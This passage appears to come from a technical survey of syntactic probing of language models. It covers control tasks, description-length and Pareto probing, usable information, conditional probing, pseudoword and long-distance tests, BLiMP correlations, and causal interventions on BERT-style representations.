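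Zhu and Rudzicz claim that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways of choosing a probe. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the vectors, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task each label depends on the word, which can be identified from its vector. If the labels were independent, no probe could do better than guessing the most common label, yet Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted 71 percent of the labels correctly. The terms that Zhu and Rudzicz dismiss as irrelevant therefore include the probe's ability to memorize, which the control task was designed to measure.

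The experiments don't show close agreement between the two criteria either. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, their rank correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. Zhu and Rudzicz say the criteria "highly agree" because these figures are similar to the correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion, but those correlations are also low, from 0.06 to 0.18. Researchers would often choose different probes depending on which criterion they used.

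### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by how well the vectors help compress the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. A trained probe lets her encode the labels in fewer bits, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message also needs bits to convey it.

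The variational code counts that cost directly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's weights $w$, and training produces a new distribution $\beta$. The total length is

$$L^{\mathrm{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\sum_i\mathbb E_{w\sim\beta}\bigl[-\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\bigr].$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels $y_i$ given the vectors $x_i$. A weight that needs little precision takes few bits to encode.

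The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without using any model, and both sides train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to encode the next block, and they then retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and block boundaries $t_1,\dots,t_S$, the length is

$$L^{\mathrm{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr).$$

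A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code, because most of the message then uses good predictions.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiments with a large MLP. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for random ones:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
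| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. They had the longer code in all ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried on this layer. That consistency is useful, but part of the difference comes from the tags rather than from ELMo. Random tags follow no rule, so the message has to convey a separate tag for each word type, whatever vectors Alice and Bob share.

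For dependency labels, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that has random weights above layer 0. At layer 1, the trained model had an accuracy of 94.0 percent and an online code of 74,000 bits, compared with 90.3 percent and 106,000 bits for the random one. They present code length as much better than accuracy at separating the two models. But the trained model makes 38 percent fewer errors, while its code is only 30 percent shorter, so for this task the error rate separates the models just as well.

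Rank has no direct role in description length. A high-rank map whose weights need little precision can have a shorter description than a low-rank map whose weights need a lot. The variational code reduces rank indirectly, because the prior that Voita and Titov chose removes unneeded neurons, and smaller layers cap the rank of the matrices between them. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the probe for ELMo's layer 1 kept 55 and 35 units for real tags but 272 and 260 for random ones.

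Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object that the result depends on the prior, which a researcher could choose to favor particular probes. The online code avoids an explicit prior but still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained. Description-length probing remains in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines the underlying quantity as the shortest code achievable within a chosen class of models, so choosing the class still involves a decision about capacity.

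### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* avoids choosing a single capacity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues train probes of many sizes and keep the Pareto-optimal ones, which form a frontier. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. If rank measures complexity, the frontier is essentially a rank sweep. In the invented sweep from earlier, the probes with ranks from 8 to 256 are all on the frontier, but the rank-768 probe isn't, because the rank-256 probe is simpler and slightly more accurate.

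For a linear classifier $p(t\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$, they measure complexity by the rank of $W$ or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

$$\operatorname{rank}(W)=\#\{i:\sigma_i>0\},\qquad \lVert W\rVert_*=\sum_i\sigma_i .$$

The nuclear norm is easier than rank to minimize by gradient descent because it changes smoothly with most small changes in $W$, while rank takes only whole-number values. Limisiewicz and Mareček's sparsity penalty on the orthogonal probe is also a nuclear-norm penalty, because the scaling weights are the singular values of $B$.

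Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues summarize each frontier by the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume. The first two columns below use rank. The last uses a parser with small MLPs and measures complexity by how well the parser fits shuffled heads in its training data. All scores are for English:

| Vectors | Tags | Dependency labels | Full parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
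| BERT (multilingual) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| fastText | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| One vector per word type, trained with the probe | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| One random vector per word type | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Contextual models have only a small lead on tagging, where assigning each word its most common tag is already 86 percent accurate. Their lead on parsing is much larger, except in Marathi, where fastText slightly outscores BERT (0.27 to 0.25). Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues conclude that probing should use harder tasks such as parsing.

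They also found that with the simplest probes, the one-hot representation, which gives each word type its own vector, beats BERT. They use this result to argue against minimizing probe complexity alone, and they criticize Hewitt and Manning's rank sweep for leaving out the one-hot baseline.

Their set-up explains at least part of that result. They train the one-hot vectors together with the probe but count only $W$ as complexity. The vectors can therefore store each word's usual tag, so a simple $W$ is enough to predict it. A $W$ of rank 2 is enough for any number of tags, since each tag can have its own direction around a circle and each word's vector can point in its tag's direction. The nuclear norm is even easier to lower, because doubling the vectors and halving $W$ halves the norm without changing any prediction.

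The missing baseline also matters less for the structural probe than for tags, since the structural probe did badly on ELMo's context-free layer.

The area under the frontier depends little on the rank at which a model's accuracy levels off. In the invented sweep, the area is 0.787 when divided by the full width of 768. A second model that needed twice the rank to reach each level of accuracy would score 0.773. The area mostly reflects the height of the plateau, because the plateau takes up most of the rank axis. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues advise publishing the curves alongside the areas, and the curves are essential for any question about the size of a subspace.

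### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. They first choose a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as linear ones, then measure uncertainty by the best prediction within that family:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log f[x](y)\bigr],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

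Here $\varnothing$ means that the predictor isn't given $X$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message makes its topic easier to predict, even though the encrypted text already determined it. Similarly, BERT can make trees easier to recover with a linear map than they were from the words.

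Under this definition, a cap on rank is part of what is measured. Let $\mathcal V_k$ contain the structural probes with at most $k$ rows, plus constant guesses. Each $\mathcal V_k$ contains $\mathcal V_{k-1}$, so usable information cannot decrease as $k$ rises. The rank sweep estimates how usable information changes with $k$, and a plateau at 64 would mean that further linear dimensions add no usable information about tree distance.

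The structural probe's loss fits this framework well. If we assume that a true distance $d$ has probability density proportional to $e^{-|d-\hat d|}$ around the predicted distance $\hat d$, the negative log-likelihood is the L1 loss for a pair of words, $|d-\hat d|$, plus a constant. Xu and colleagues use the same kind of density to show that mean absolute deviation is a special case of their entropy.

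They also give the case for limits a statistical basis. If log probabilities lie between $-C$ and $C$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$, an estimate from $N$ examples differs from the true usable information by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak R_N+2C\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}} .$$

$\mathfrak R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples. A larger family may find more information, but it also increases this bound on the error. Training a structural probe on random trees gives a rough empirical version of the same measure.

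Hewitt and colleagues extended usable information to ask what a model adds to a baseline. An ordinary comparison subtracts the score for context-free vectors from the score for contextual ones. If a contextual layer encodes only the unusual uses of each word, this comparison could be negative even though the layer adds something new. Their conditional probing gives the probe the baseline vectors $b$ in both cases:

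$$\mathrm{Perf}([b;h])-\mathrm{Perf}([b;0]).$$

Here $h$ is the contextual vector, 0 is a placeholder filled with zeros, and Perf is the probe's performance. When performance is measured by cross-entropy, the difference estimates the usable information that $h$ adds to $b$.

Conditioning on layer 0 helps settle whether layer 1 or layer 2 of ELMo encodes grammar better. Hewitt and Liang suspected that layer 1 led only because probes could read word identity from it more easily. For coarse part-of-speech tags, layer 1 leads by 0.04 bits in the ordinary comparison (0.20 against 0.16), but by only 0.02 bits after conditioning (0.22 against 0.20). For dependency labels, conditioning reduces the lead from 0.18 bits to 0.13 (1.00 against 0.87). Easier access to word identity therefore explains only part of layer 1's advantage.

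These experiments use linear classifiers with no limit on rank. Hewitt and colleagues treat each choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property, without naming one family as correct, and cite the structural probe as an example. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to comparing representations, and notes that highly non-linear encoding can leave total information high but usable information low.

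Conditional probing would also suit the structural probe, because it controls for the vocabulary shortcut, which random trees do not. We could join each word's layer 0 vector to its contextual vector, train $B$ on the combined vectors, and then repeat the training with the contextual half set to zero. Both probes could memorize how particular words tend to attach, so most of the benefit of memorizing should cancel out when we compare them. Repeating the comparison at each maximum rank would show how many dimensions the probe needs to capture what context adds.

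## What a low-rank subspace picks up besides syntax

A probe that can't fit random trees may still recover parse trees from word order and word meaning instead of syntax. Linking each word to the next finds almost half of the edges in English parse trees, and words that belong together in meaning, such as *eat* and *bread*, often share an edge. A 64-row map that relied on these clues would be using real information in the vectors, so a test with random trees would not reveal the problem. The orthogonal probe gives some reason for concern, since about a fifth of its dimensions for tree distance also served for distance in the sentence.

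### Nonsense sentences

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on grammatical but meaningless sentences. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the English Web Treebank's test sentences with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing. *The dogs chase a cat* might become *The flonks drobe a smeeth*. Each pseudoword has the same grammatical form as the word it replaces, so the parse tree stays the same.

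They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested them on both kinds of sentence. They scored the structural probe on distance correlation and the parser from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, now called the perceptron probe, on UUAS. A probe that relied on sentence structure alone should do equally well on both kinds of sentence.

Both probes did worse on nonsense text with all three models. The perceptron probe lost 15.4 UUAS points on average. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with position vectors.

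A useful baseline for the structural probe is a fixed tree for each sentence length, built from the edges that occur most often at that length. It ignores the words, so it scores the same on ordinary and nonsense sentences. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from .078 on ordinary sentences to .037 on nonsense, and RoBERTa's fell from .074 to .017. GPT-2 scored .580 on nonsense, just below the .584 of a left-to-right chain.

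Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning. But replacing a word with a pseudoword removes grammatical information as well as meaning. For example, *give* can take two objects, and a model that has learned this has learned some syntax.

Language models split unfamiliar words into pieces, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the vector of the first piece, which may also have put GPT-2 at a disadvantage on pseudowords. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so that vector can't reflect the word's ending, which is often the best clue to whether a pseudoword is a noun or a verb. BERT and RoBERTa process text in both directions, so their vectors can reflect the ending.

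Hall Maudslay and Cotterell warn that the drop may reflect a weakness in the probes rather than in the models. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but the researchers had too few pseudowords for that. Arps and colleagues did train phrase-structure probes on an easier kind of nonsense, and RoBERTa kept most of its lead over an untrained network. This suggests that probes learn to use clues from meaning when these are available, but can recover much of the tree without them.

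Neither experiment shows whether a lower rank helps. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell chose the rank by random search between 1 and the full width. If clues from meaning lie in separate directions and add little accuracy, a low maximum rank should make the probe drop them first. The accuracy gap between ordinary and nonsense sentences would then shrink as $k$ falls.

### Distant and deeply nested words

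Word order is harder to remove than meaning, because English grammar depends on it. We can instead check whether a probe also finds links between words that are far apart. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, did this for the structural probe and the Polar Probe, which also predicts the type and direction of each link. They trained both on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then compared accuracy on edges with different properties:

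- linear distance, the number of positions between the two words in the sentence
- the depth of the head in the tree
- the surprisal of each word, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it after the preceding words

On the English Web Treebank, the probes' accuracy fell with linear distance and depth but hardly changed with surprisal. At a depth of 10, the probes did about as well as a spanning tree built from the raw vectors. Over all edges, they were far more accurate than that tree and a baseline that used only linear distance.

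Distance and depth tend to increase together in natural text, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences that vary them separately. To vary distance, they put adverbs between subject and verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb edge by about 40 percentage points.

The test sentences varied depth by nesting clauses, as in *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*. The innermost subject and verb, *fox* and *protects*, are always adjacent, but accuracy on the edge between them fell as the nesting increased. The raw vectors did as well as the probes on this edge, so predicting it correctly is no evidence for a special subspace.

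The probes also fail on some simple sentences. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the subject is *mouse*, but the Polar Probe tends to link *moves* to both nouns, and most of its parses are wrong. BERT-large is somewhat less prone to this error.

The probe's errors must also depend on the forms of the words, since they vary even when word order stays the same. The probe makes more errors when the two nouns match in number, as *mouse* and *cat* do, than when one is singular and the other plural. A noun that agrees with the verb is easier to mistake for its subject, so agreement is a misleading grammatical clue here.

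Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes for these failures. Most edges in the training data join adjacent words, which may bias the probe towards short links. The models may also encode syntax non-linearly, or may not encode these structures accurately. The first is the easiest to test, by training a probe on data with more long links.

They also take the weak effect of surprisal to suggest that probes should generalize better to nonsensical sentences than to long or deep links. The results with pseudowords are a reason for caution. A surprising word is usually still a familiar one. Every word in Chomsky's *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* is unexpected, but a model can learn from its training text that *green* is usually an adjective and *sleep* usually a verb. It can't learn this about a pseudoword like *flonks*. Low sensitivity to surprisal therefore doesn't show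 that a probe can work without information about particular words.

### Which relations a 64-row probe recovers

Vigneaux and colleagues asked why a probe with 64 rows recovers some relations much better than others. Frequency doesn't explain the difference. The probe recovers passive auxiliaries far better than adverbial clauses, though the training data have similar numbers of edges for the two (7,448 and 6,210).

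The distance between linked words explains more. At least 90% of the links in multi-word expressions join adjacent words, while covering the same share of adverbial clause links requires including distances up to 17. In BERT-base, accuracy for most relations falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of distance, but it stays almost flat for clauses that serve as objects, such as *he needs cookies* in *I think he needs cookies*.

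The other factor is the diversity of a relation's heads. Vigneaux and colleagues measure it with a version of entropy that takes account of similar words:

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of the relation's edges that have the word $x$ as their head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the cosine similarity of the fastText vectors for $x$ and $y$, with negative values set to zero. For a relation with two equally common heads, $H$ is 1 bit if the heads are unrelated, as with ordinary entropy, but 0.15 bits if their similarity is 0.8.

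A regression on length and diversity explains 74 percent of the variation in accuracy between the 42 relations in BERT-base:

| Property of the relation | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of heads (bits) | −0.082 | 0.014 |
| Mean of log distance | −0.252 | 0.030 |
| Standard deviation of log distance | +0.163 | 0.066 |

One extra bit of diversity goes with a drop of about 8 percentage points at equal distances. With natural logarithms, doubling the length of every link goes with a drop of about 17 points. The coefficients have the same signs in all five models, although the one for spread is not significant in ModernBERT.

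Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diversity as a limit on abstraction. A model with a fully abstract representation of *subject* would mark a subject the same way whatever its verb, so the variety of verbs wouldn't matter. But some labels cover several constructions. The label for coordination, for instance, applies to pairs of nouns, verbs and adjectives, so its diverse heads partly reflect diverse syntax.

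The rank may matter too, because relations with varied heads may need more directions than a 64-row map can provide. If the coefficient for diversity shrank at $k=256$, the limit on rank would be partly responsible for the effect.

As a control, Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a RoBERTa model trained on sentences with shuffled words. The effects of distance and diversity disappeared or changed sign, which they take as evidence that neither is an artifact of the treebank or the metric. However, the probe's best UUAS on this model was only 9.3 percent, which is no better than chance. Sentences in the development set average about 21 words, and a random tree on 21 words contains any given edge with a probability of 2/21, or 9.5 percent.

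The shuffled model's UUAS is suspiciously low, between 8.4 and 9.3 at every layer. Its input vectors identify words, and ELMo's context-free vectors scored 26.8 from word identity alone. Something may have gone wrong in extracting the vectors or training the probe. Even if nothing did, we can't use a model in which the probe finds no trees to determine whether the other models' trees come from syntax or from word order.

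### Probe accuracy and grammatical judgements

A probe could read syntax correctly from a subspace that the model doesn't use, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for a connection with the model's behaviour using BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs that differ minimally, such as *The cats sleep* and *The cats sleeps*. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 13 grammatical phenomena.

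They trained three probes on each of 32 models: a structural probe with 256 rows, an orthogonal probe with the model's full width, and a probe that predicts each word's head. They then tested whether models with more accurate probes on BLiMP's grammatical sentences also had higher BLiMP scores:

| Probe | Slope | *p* | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | .117 | .049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | .157 | .035 |
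| Head word | 0.000 | .998 | −.033 |

None of the slopes differs significantly from zero. The first slope corresponds to 1.3 extra points on BLiMP for every 10 extra points of UUAS. Its *p*-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 3.0 points. So the data rule out a strong linear relationship between the two scores but not a modest one.

Even a positive correlation would have been hard to interpret, because a model with better vectors may do better on everything. To measure general quality, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe on a task unrelated to syntax. It takes pairs of words in a sentence that have the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their context-free GloVe vectors. If this probe's performance predicts BLiMP scores as well as a syntactic probe's does, general quality could explain the correlation instead of syntax.

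They checked that the control probe ignores context by giving it 500 words, each in ten different sentences. The models' vectors for a word varied between sentences, but the vectors the probe mapped them to hardly did.

Agreement between a pronoun such as *herself* and the noun it refers to was the only phenomenon that correlated significantly with a syntactic probe. The correlation held when the control probe was added to the regression. But the control probe, which had learned nothing about grammatical forms, correlated with performance on irregular word forms. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single correlation.

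They also note that the orthogonal probe's greater capacity did not improve the fit, and suggest that its additional dimensions are "extra". This fits the earlier finding that most of an orthogonal probe's weights shrink to nearly zero. But the comparison is weak evidence about rank, because neither probe predicts the overall BLiMP score, so it can't show which dimensions are useful. For pronoun agreement, the orthogonal probe does fit better, with an adjusted $R^2$ of .364 compared with .268.

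A model can depend on its syntactic subspace even when UUAS and BLiMP scores are uncorrelated across models. Suppose three models have UUAS scores of 70, 75 and 80 and BLiMP scores of 82, 80 and 82, which gives a correlation of zero. If removing the syntactic subspace lowers every BLiMP score by 20 points, all three models depend on it, but the differences in their BLiMP scores come from something else, such as their training data. UUAS may also vary for reasons that don't affect behaviour, for example if one model encodes trees less linearly than another.

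The null result shows that we can't rank models by grammatical ability using their probe scores. It can't show whether a given model uses its syntactic subspace, and neither could a strong correlation.

Comparisons within each model are more relevant to this question. Agarwal and colleagues used four difficult sets of sentence pairs, two on subject–verb agreement and two on long-distance dependencies. For each set, they identified an edge that seems critical, such as the one between subject and verb, and checked whether the structural probe found it in the same cases where the model chose the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 percent of the time for most models.

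The match rate expected by chance depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed, so those rates may not be at chance even though they look like it. If the probe finds the edge half the time and the model's answers are unrelated to it, the two match 50 percent of the time. If both succeed 90 percent of the time, they match 82 percent of the time even when unrelated.

They also compared whole trees. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they judged correctly. This is better evidence of a disconnect than the correlation across models, but the probe may miss an edge that the model represents in some other way.

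### Changing the vectors

To find out whether a model uses a representation, we can change the representation and see whether the output changes. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) did this with ambiguous sentences such as *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling*. If *were* fills the blank, both the boy and the dog are falling, but if *was* fills it, only the dog is falling, because *and* then joins two clauses. The two readings have different parse trees.

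The method starts with BERT's vectors for the sentence at one layer. It keeps the probe fixed and adjusts the vectors by gradient descent until the probe predicts the tree for one of the readings. The remaining layers then process the adjusted vectors and fill in the blank. If BERT uses the same information as the probe, adjusting the vectors to match the tree for the plural reading should make *were* more likely.

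At layers 4 to 21 of BERT-large, vectors adjusted to the plural tree with the most effective distance probe gave plural verbs a significantly higher probability than vectors adjusted to the singular tree. A second set of sentences gave similar results. Depth probes had no consistent effect. The interventions had only small, inconsistent effects on a BERT trained to answer questions, even though the adjusted vectors had the intended trees.

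This is good evidence that BERT uses something like tree distance, because both trees are valid and each shifts the output in the grammatically expected direction. It is weaker evidence that BERT uses the low-rank subspace, because the most effective probe was a three-layer non-linear network and the linear distance probe had smaller effects.

For a linear structural probe, the gradient of a squared distance is

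$$\nabla_{h_i}\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2=2B^\top B(h_i-h_j),$$

which is a combination of the rows of $B$. Plain gradient descent would therefore change the vectors only within the syntactic subspace. But Tucker and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each coordinate separately and so can move the vectors in other directions as well. Projecting each step back onto the subspace would give a cleaner test.

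In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022), Eisape and colleagues also intervened on GPT-2's internal states as it generated text, so the approach isn't limited to models that fill in blanks.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that a model may store the same syntactic information twice. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses the other, changing the probe's copy does not affect the output, even though the model uses syntax.

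To look for such copies, they estimated how much information each half of BERT-base's vectors carries about a word's depth in the tree. At layer 4, the first half carries 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7, so the halves share most of this information. This is weaker evidence of copies than it seems, because mutual information includes information that a simple probe couldn't read.

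Their remedy, which gives more direct evidence, is to train the probe with dropout on its inputs so that it has to learn to use every copy. Interventions on the original BERT had little or no effect with standard depth probes, as in 2021, but had much larger effects in the expected direction with 40 percent dropout. Tucker and colleagues also report that some models trained for other tasks use syntax, and that adding syntactic information to the vectors improved a question-answering model. The earlier failure on question answering may therefore have been a false negative.

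Redundancy can also make a low-rank subspace a disadvantage in an intervention. If a model stores the same tree distances in two separate sets of 64 dimensions, the probe's performance levels off at rank 64, but we might have to change all 128 dimensions to change the tree that the model uses.
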